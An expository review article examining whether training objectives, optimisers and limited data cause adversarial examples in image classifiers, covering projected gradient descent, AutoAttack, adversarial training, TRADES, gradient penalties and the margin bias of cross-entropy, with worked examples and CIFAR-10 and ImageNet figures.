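# Do Training Objectives, Training Procedures and Limited Data Cause Adversarial Examples?

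## What adversarial examples are and how their causes are disputed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model now gives a wrong answer, although the change is too slight to alter a person's answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known picture in which an image classifier recognises a panda, then reports a gibbon with high confidence after a faint, noise-like pattern is added to the photograph. Whoever makes such a pattern searches for the change that does most damage to the model's answer, rather than adding noise at random. Speech recognisers and malware detectors have the same weakness, but most of the research, and most of the argument about causes, concerns images.

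That argument has two main sides. In the training account, models are vulnerable because of what the training objective rewards, which solution the optimiser reaches, and what data is available. In the geometric account, the cause is the shape of high-dimensional spaces, in which almost every point may lie close to a boundary between classes.

### Budgets, norms and margins

The attacker can change the input by at most ε, the perturbation budget, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

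Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers, which are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (8 of the 255 steps in which an image file stores brightness) and 0.5 in ℓ2. An attacker could use the whole ℓ2 budget on one colour value, moving it through half its range, or spread it evenly, moving every value by about 2.3 steps. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that these budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters an image's true label. They also grant that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an attacker might rotate or recolour a picture instead.

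Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change within the budget ε. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer, so an input counts towards robust accuracy when the classifier labels it correctly and its margin exceeds ε. A classifier can have high standard accuracy and no robust accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a common image network, that had 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

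Some theorists count an altered input as adversarial whenever the model's answer changes, while others count it only if the new answer is wrong for the altered input itself. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the two definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and only small alterations are allowed. They differ for a perfect classifier, which never gives a wrong answer but can still change its answer when the input is altered.

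### How researchers estimate robust accuracy

Researchers cannot check every point within a perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient method is known. Researchers instead attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack could lower.

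The usual attack is projected gradient descent, which holds the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel. The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attack then moves the pixels one step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the budget if the step overshot, and repeats.

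Gradient-based attacks can fail without any visible sign. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss tends to stop rising after a few iterations. Another problem is that very confident networks give the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the raw class scores of one published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant, the same attack became much more effective, even though the division changes none of the network's decisions.

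Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- a similar attack on a loss that rescaling the class scores does not affect;
- a search for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model.

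On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. This matters for claims about causes, because a training method that only hides the gradients will appear to make a model robust.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes models that have zero gradients, give partly random answers or run an optimisation while classifying, since these features often make attacks fail without making the model much more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, which were trained to minimise the loss on attacked images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 budget has 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy. For 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models under that budget, Bunzel found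 the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture. These 41 models were on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinarily trained networks.

### How small changes add up in a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough to work out the effect by hand. It computes a score, w·x + b, by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding everything up, and it picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A change η to the input moves the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker does best by moving every input value the full distance ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the contributions point the same way:

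largest shift = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

In a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of +1 or −1, changing each input by up to ε = 8/255 can shift the score by at most 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If each input changes by ε with a random sign, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε√3,072, or about 1.7. Random noise is therefore very unlikely to change the classification of an image with a score of 50, but a deliberate attack of the same size can. The image's ℓ∞ margin is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 50/3,072, which is about 4 of the 255 brightness steps.

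Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this calculation and tried it on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people still read them easily. For deep networks, they used the same idea as an approximation, called the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

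This arithmetic gives some support to both accounts, because the number of inputs comes from the task and the weights come from training. If the weights kept their Euclidean length of about 55 but all of it were on a single input, the worst shift would fall from 96 to 1.7. But a classifier that used only one colour value would be useless on photographs. The question is whether the task allows weights that are both accurate and hard to exploit, and whether training would find them.

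### The dispute since 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the first publication to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails to get them past linear filters. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed how tiny the changes could be. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Biggio and colleagues independently showed the same weakness in 2013.

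Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values valid. They succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network with two hidden layers got every training image wrong after an average change of 0.065 per pixel. Random noise more than four times as large, with a standard deviation of 0.3, produced an error rate of only 4.3%.

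This contrast led them to picture adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. They suggested that the pockets might be extremely rare yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test image. That would explain how a network can do well on ordinary test data and still be fragile. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

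Another experiment by Szegedy and colleagues is evidence that the pockets are not accidents of a single training run. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half caused 43% errors in a network trained on the other, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. At the original size the effect was much weaker, 5.9% against 2.4%. Because some adversarial examples fooled both networks even though they had no training images in common, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that overfitting to a particular training set could not be the full explanation.

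In 2014, researchers began to suspect that training itself causes adversarial examples. Gu and Rigazio (2014) concluded in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the solution lay in new training procedures and objective functions. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a large enough network can represent a function that resists perturbation, but that "standard supervised training does not specify" any such resistance. But they also blamed the near-linear behaviour of networks with many inputs, so both sides of the dispute have cited their paper in support.

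Researchers who replied with geometric arguments went further, claiming that under some conditions no training method could prevent adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace these arguments to Gilmer and colleagues, who studied artificial data lying on concentric high-dimensional spheres. Later theorems covered broader families of data, and Shafahi and colleagues extended the conclusion to perfect classifiers, provided that no class is too concentrated in a small part of the input space. Most of these proofs rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions almost every point lies near any set of non-negligible probability. Whether photographs meet the conditions is a separate question. Pal and colleagues have shown that robust classification can be possible when each class is confined to small regions well away from the others.

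Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted hypothesis in 2020, and researchers have proposed more since. For instance, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples partly to networks representing more features than they have neurons, which makes the features interfere with one another.

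### Three claims about training

"Training is at fault" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that adversarial examples arise because the training objective is wrong. Standard training minimises the average loss on the unmodified training examples, which does not include the loss at the points around them. If this claim is right, a perfect optimiser with unlimited data could still produce a fragile model, because a fragile model can minimise that objective. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the highest loss within the perturbation budget around each example.

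Another claim is that the training procedure causes adversarial examples. Many different networks can fit the same training data equally well, but an optimiser tends to produce one kind, a tendency known as implicit bias. It may produce a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the data as well. In that case, a different optimiser or starting point could help without changing the objective or the data.

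The remaining claim is that the training data are too few or too uniform. These are different problems, since adding near-identical images makes a dataset larger but not more varied. A finite sample does not determine how the classifier should behave between the examples, and a model can be robust around its training images but fragile around new ones. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

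These claims are compatible. A better objective may need more data before it helps, so the standard objective could still be at fault even if adversarial training gives disappointing results or extra data improves them.

### What would tell the accounts apart

If no robust and accurate classifier exists for a task, changing the training cannot produce one. So it matters whether one exists for the tasks people care about. Prach and Lampert point to humans, who are usually both accurate and robust at recognising things, as evidence that one does. This is persuasive but perhaps not conclusive, because Wiyatno and colleagues cite evidence that images made to fool networks can also fool people who see them only briefly.

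A more direct check is to measure the distance between images from different classes. If they always lie more than 2ε apart, no point is within ε of images from two classes, so a classifier can give every point within ε of an image that image's label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found this separation in four image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, apart from a handful of very noisy examples. I think this finding applies to clean images of the kind that benchmarks contain, and it covers only the images measured, not every image that the classes could contain.

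More training data does not always make an accurate classifier robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes an artificial task in which any classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it learns from. The example does not establish that recognising photographs is such a task.

The other test is to change only the training, keeping the input dimension and architecture fixed, and see whether the vulnerability goes away. If it does, dimension and architecture cannot be sufficient causes. In an early experiment of this kind, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut one type of network's error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the true robustness was probably lower.

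The leaderboard figures don't isolate the effect of training, even though they look stronger, because the best CIFAR-10 model is also a much larger network than the WideResNet-28-10 with 0% robust accuracy. Attacks still lower the best model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Defenders of the training account can attribute this remaining drop to missing data or imperfect optimisation, while defenders of the geometric account can attribute it to a vulnerability that no training will remove.

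Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the dimension while keeping the subject matter the same, by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. They found that attacks became easier as the resolution rose. They also found that the image classes became more tightly localised, contrary to the assumptions of most of the theorems. They leave open whether the effect comes from geometry acting together with the data or from the architecture of the networks.

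## The training objective and what it leaves out

Suppose a classifier must separate two training points on a line, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at +1, by choosing a threshold. Thresholds at 0 and 0.99 both make no errors, but with the threshold at 0.99, moving the positive point just over 0.01 toward the threshold causes it to be misclassified. An objective that counts errors on the training points gives both thresholds the same score.

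Cross-entropy, the loss that networks usually minimise, doesn't rule out the fragile threshold either. Suppose a classifier computes the score 1,000 × (x − 0.99) and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. The positive point, at x = 1, has a score of 10, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995 and the loss is about 0.00005. If an attacker with a budget of 0.1 moves the point to 0.9, the score drops to −90 and the loss rises to 90.

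More data would not help if every new example also fell at −1 or +1. Standard training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss,

E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where the average runs over the inputs x and labels y that actually occur. An input that never occurs has no influence on this average, however close it lies to one that does. The robust objective replaces each loss with the worst one within the budget:

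E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε.

With ε = 0.1, only thresholds between −0.9 and 0.9 avoid errors under attack.

Averaging the loss over random points near each example is a poor substitute for this maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise that moved each pixel up or down by the full budget. It still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. When each pixel's noise was drawn uniformly from the range the budget allows, the error rate was 90.4%. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, as they do in a linear classifier, so harmful combinations rarely occur during training.

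### The first case against the objective

Gu and Rigazio were the first to attribute adversarial examples to the training objective, and they did so after a defence they tried had failed. They trained four small networks on MNIST and found small changes that fooled them on at least 99.6% of digits. Then they tried to clean up the attacked images. Blurring cut a convolutional network's error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on ordinary digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

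An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, did much better. Gu and Rigazio trained one to turn attacked digits back into the originals. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, this cut the error rate on attacked digits from 99.9% to 2.3%. The autoencoders also removed at least 90% of the errors when the attacks came from networks not used in training. Even a denoising autoencoder trained only on random noise cut the error rate to 5.0%.

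But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the stacked network, they needed smaller changes than for the classifier alone. The average distortion, their measure of how much an attack alters the pixels, fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for one network and from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional network. They suggested that the autoencoder had added blind spots of its own because its training did not involve the classification task.

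They concluded that the trouble lay in "intrinsic deficiencies in the training procedure and objective function" more than in the network's topology, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections. Their remedy was a contractive penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with the sensitivity of the output to the input:

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∂f(x)/∂x‖

Here f(x) is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty term is small, slight changes to a training example barely change the output. Calculating the term for a whole network required too much computation, so Gu and Rigazio penalised the sensitivity of each layer to the one before it. In the network with 100-unit layers, attacks still succeeded on every digit, but the distortion they needed rose from 0.084 to 0.107. The error on ordinary digits also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%.

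These experiments don't fully support the conclusion. Without any penalty, distortion ranged from 0.084 to 0.098 across the four networks, so the effect of topology was more than half the penalty's largest effect. Adding random noise to every layer during training also worked nearly as well as the penalty. In the network with 200-unit layers, noise raised distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, and the penalty raised it to 0.102.

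Gu and Rigazio also call adversarial examples an "intrinsic property of any feed-forward architecture", which seems to contradict blaming training. The two statements are compatible if the first is about whether adversarial examples exist and the second is about how much the input must change to produce one. Some change will always make a classifier give a different answer, since an attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace the whole image. Gu and Rigazio say the amount of noise an attack needs is what matters, and they expected better training to raise it.

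### Training on the worst case

The worst-case objective became practical for deep networks with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Their version of adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
2. Attack the current network with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255.
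3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

The third step treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights would require a new attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The networks tested were not smooth, and the attack only approximates the worst point, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

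A gradient attack might also miss points within the allowed perturbation where the loss is much higher. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

The quality of the inner attack strongly affects the result. A network trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of images that such attacks produce, but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Network size matters too. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every image the same label, though they could learn to classify ordinary images accurately when trained without attacks.

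"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best MNIST network had 98.8% standard accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while the same architecture reached 95.2% standard accuracy with standard training. The paper calls the CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory", and larger networks trained on more data have since been much more robust.

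*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* compared training objectives on the same CIFAR-10 images. Standard training gave 93.81% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on test images, while adversarial training gave 83.51% and 43.51%. Changing the objective therefore removed a large part of the vulnerability. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was about 93% on the training images, so the optimiser had come close to meeting the new objective, and most of the remaining failures occurred on images the network had not seen.

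### Penalising the gradient without an attack

A method developed from Gu and Rigazio's penalty approximates the worst-case loss with less computation. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly ∇L · δ, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. As with a linear classifier, the worst change under an ℓ∞ limit of ε moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, which raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁. Adding this term to the ordinary loss penalises sensitivity without running any attack.

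For years, gradient penalties gave disappointing results. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested an earlier gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and measured 95.34% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The gradient penalty in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reached 21.32% robust accuracy, about half that of adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported results competitive with adversarial training but acknowledged that earlier evidence was mixed.

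Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, traced much of the trouble with gradient penalties to the ReLU, a common network unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly a short distance from a training image, so a small gradient at the image does not guarantee that the gradient stays small nearby. When they replaced the ReLUs in a standard image network with smooth units, the gradient penalty did almost as well as adversarial training. With ReLUs, the network could not fit the penalised objective at all.

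They then applied the penalty to a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network with smooth units, on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Standard training gave 84.19% standard and 0% robust accuracy. The gradient penalty gave 77.78% and 51.58%, and adversarial training gave 77.20% and 56.12%. Each batch took about 63% as long with the penalty as with adversarial training.

This result is some of the better evidence that the objective matters, because the penalised network trained only on natural images and still gained more than 50 points of robust accuracy. It is also evidence against blaming the objective alone, because whether the same penalty worked depended on the network's units, which are part of the architecture.

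### The cost in standard accuracy

In these comparisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images. Ordinary models had also shown hints of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. But those classifiers also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

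*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* describes an artificial task in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. One strong feature equals the label, which is +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of the many weak features is a small number η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of many is very reliable. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average's sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

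An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount, so that their average points to the wrong class about 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature barely changes.

On this data, any classifier with standard accuracy close to 100% must have low robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier has 99% standard accuracy and the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it errs on at most a fifth of that 5% and must go against the strong feature on the rest. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks just like a natural input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore assigns it to the other class at least four times in five. Under attack, it is right on at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right,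 which is 19% of all inputs. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The paper proves that a linear classifier trained on the average loss does not learn this solution, even with unlimited data, and reaches over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives 95% on both. In this task the objective clearly makes the classifier fragile, and changing it lowers standard accuracy from over 99% to 95%.

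Zhang and colleagues built a simpler example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every unaltered input correctly gets every attacked input wrong, because an attack can always move the input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, whether or not they are attacked.

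They then separated two ways in which a classifier can fail under attack. Either its answer was wrong before the attack, or its answer was right but the input lay within ε of the decision boundary:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second, which doesn't use the label, finds the image x′ within the budget whose predicted probabilities differ most from those for x, and penalises that difference, measured by D. A larger β puts more weight on stability. *SORA* (2026) still uses TRADES as a baseline, with β = 6 and D set to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ).

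When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, but standard accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, the same change lowered standard accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, so the loss in standard accuracy depends heavily on the task.

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% standard and 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, against 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap in robust accuracy after retraining both methods on a similar network and testing them with AutoAttack. TRADES reached 51.88% and adversarial training 50.96%, while adversarial training was about two points more accurate on unaltered images.

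### Whether the cost is inherent

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* disputes that the artificial task resembles image recognition. In that task, the weak features of the two classes overlap, and the attacker needs a budget of at least 2η. In common image benchmarks, pictures from different classes lie much further apart than an attacker can move them within the budget.

With classes that far apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is both accurate and robust. The paper concludes that the trade-off is a consequence of current methods and "not intrinsic". But the construction assumes that the classifier knows every image each class could contain, which a learner has to work out from limited data. The construction therefore shows that an accurate and robust classifier is possible for such classes, but not that training can find one.

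Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that, with limited data, training for robustness can reduce accuracy even when a perfect solution exists. A simplified version of their example has two inputs, and the target equals the first. The learner predicts the target with a weighted sum of the inputs, using the smallest weights that fit its data. At first its data contain no information about either input, so both weights are 0. Then it receives one correct example in which both inputs and the target equal 1, and the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½.

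The first weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the inputs vary independently around zero and the second has ten times the variance of the first, this correct example raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.75, in units of the first input's variance. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, which can make predictions worse in the same way. In this linear setting, the harm disappears once the examples determine every weight.

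On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training gave lower standard accuracy than ordinary training, but that the gap shrank as they used more labelled images. They suggested that it might vanish with unlimited data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reported instead that adversarial training could help standard accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when they were many. Both findings could be right if the loss in accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. The experiments were limited to the available images, so what happens with unlimited data remains a guess.

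One remedy is robust self-training, which Carmon et al. and two other groups introduced in 2019. It uses unlabelled data to keep the robust model's predictions close to an ordinary model's. Raghunathan et al. proved that it removes the loss of accuracy in linear regression when the labels contain no noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both standard and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone.

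Two theoretical results from 2026 give different answers for different settings. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. They compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on unaltered data. For a perturbation budget ε, the two differ by a distance of at most order √ε, or order ε when the Bayes classifier is regular enough. A small budget therefore requires moving the boundary only slightly, although the loss in accuracy also depends on how much data lies in the strip the boundary crosses.

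*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) concerns a much more restricted model, a simplified transformer that learns to classify from examples in its input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers this model's standard accuracy by a fixed amount in some settings and not at all in others.

For some tasks and some families of classifier, then, robustness does lower accuracy. The case that this loss is unavoidable for photographs looks weak, because the classes are far apart and people can be both accurate and robust. But no training method has eliminated the loss yet. Bunzel found that recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than early ones did, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

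### Recent changes to the objective

Much recent work tries to lessen this drawback by adjusting the worst-case objective. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) mentions attempts to reweight parts of the input, regularise the network's attention and reformulate the labels. *MemLoss* (2025) describes a method that stores and reuses adversarial examples from earlier in training, and reports gains in both standard and robust accuracy.

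Wang and colleagues asked which training images need strong attacks. They singled out images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. This suggests that adversarial training loses some accuracy on images near the decision boundary while gaining little robustness.

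Their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on those images. It also makes two altered copies of an image, such as a cropped one and a flipped one, attacks both, and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two copies, blended in the same way. They compared RAAT with earlier objectives on CIFAR-10, using the same small network (ResNet-18) for each. One earlier objective, MART, gives misclassified examples more weight. Another, Cons-AT, encourages matching predictions for attacks on two altered copies of an image.

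| Objective | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under a 10-step attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 53.20% | 47.72% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 54.55% | 47.94% |

A weak attack can overstate how much a method improves robustness. MART appears to add almost two points of robustness to adversarial training when tested with the 10-step attack, but the gain disappears under AutoAttack. MART also lowers standard accuracy by five points.

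Wang and colleagues also added their changes to a stronger existing method and reached 82.76% standard and 51.65% robust accuracy with another small network. Plain adversarial training had already reached 83.50% and 49.89% on that type of network with weight averaging, a 2018 technique that averages the weights over the course of training. On networks of this size, with no extra data, adopting the worst-case loss added more than 40 points of robust accuracy, and years of refinements to it have added about two more.

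## Cross-entropy and small margins

Adversarial training usually keeps cross-entropy as its loss and, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points out, computes it on perturbed inputs. Some researchers think cross-entropy itself is partly responsible for adversarial examples. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) argued in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* that minimising it by gradient descent can leave the decision boundary much closer to the training points than necessary.

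Nar and colleagues began with an older observation that some support vector machines resist adversarial examples better than neural networks do. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed this to the networks being too linear. Nar and colleagues suspected that a difference in training mattered. Training a support vector machine means searching for the boundary with the largest margin, while training a network means following the gradient of cross-entropy.

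### How the bias can shrink the margin

Training with cross-entropy can favour a large margin. Suppose a linear classifier with score w·x and no bias can classify every training point correctly. Gradient descent on cross-entropy then makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) credits this result to work from 2018 and adds that other optimisers, such as Adam, favour different solutions.

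Adding a bias b changes the outcome, because gradient descent treats b like one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1. The classifier now tends towards the solution that minimises

‖w‖² + b²

among those that score at least 1 on every point of one class and at most −1 on every point of the other. A support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone. Since the margin is 1/‖w‖, a solution that saves on b by using larger weights has a smaller margin.

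Suppose the positive class has one training point at (11, 1) and the negative class has one at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 10, at distance 1 from each point. It has w = (1, 0) and b = −10, so ‖w‖² + b² = 101. The weights (1, −5) with a bias of −5 give the two points the same scores, +1 and −1, but ‖w‖² + b² is only 1 + 25 + 25 = 51, the lowest possible. Gradient descent therefore tends to the boundary x₁ = 5x₂ + 5, whose margin is 1/√26, or about 0.2.

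This boundary still passes halfway between the points, but at a steep tilt. An attacker can cross it by moving (11, 1) to about (10.96, 1.19), a change mostly in the second coordinate. That coordinate is the same for both points, so it carries no information about the class, and the classifier uses it only as a second bias.

The theorem of Nar and colleagues covers any separable points in an affine subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. In each direction perpendicular to the subspace, all the points have the same coordinate, Δₖ. If γ is the best possible margin, and the weights are scaled so that the smallest gap between the scores of opposite classes is 2, gradient descent on cross-entropy gives a margin of at most

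1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ Δₖ²),

where B is the bias it ends up with. In the example, γ = 1, B = −5 and the only Δ is 1, so the bound is exactly 1/√26.

Nar and colleagues inferred that margins are likely to get worse as the data occupy fewer dimensions, because more directions are then perpendicular to the data and the sum grows. This doesn't follow, because B can shrink as the sum grows. If the second coordinate of both points were 10 instead of 1, the bias would be only about −0.1 and the margin would be 0.71. If that coordinate were 0, the margin would be the full 1. The margin depends on where the data lie relative to the origin, as well as on how many dimensions they fill.

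Two other changes fix the example while keeping cross-entropy. Subtracting the average point, (10, 1), from both points restores the margin to 1. Training the bias faster also helps. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the theory to a bias with its own learning rate, which rescales the penalty on b². If the bias learns 100 times as fast as the weights, its penalty falls to a hundredth of its original size and the margin in the example rises to 0.995. So the small margin comes from combining cross-entropy with a particular optimiser and particular data.

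### From linear classifiers to networks

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier whose inputs, called features, are the outputs of the penultimate layer. Nar and colleagues argued that these features usually occupy few dimensions. They proved that if the penultimate layer is linear and its weights start at zero, the features of all training points lie on one line through the origin. They also trained an ordinary ReLU network on a two-class task from CIFAR-10. With momentum, a common variant of gradient descent, the features filled only two dimensions. With Adam or batch normalisation, about 20 of the 84 dimensions held almost all the variance.

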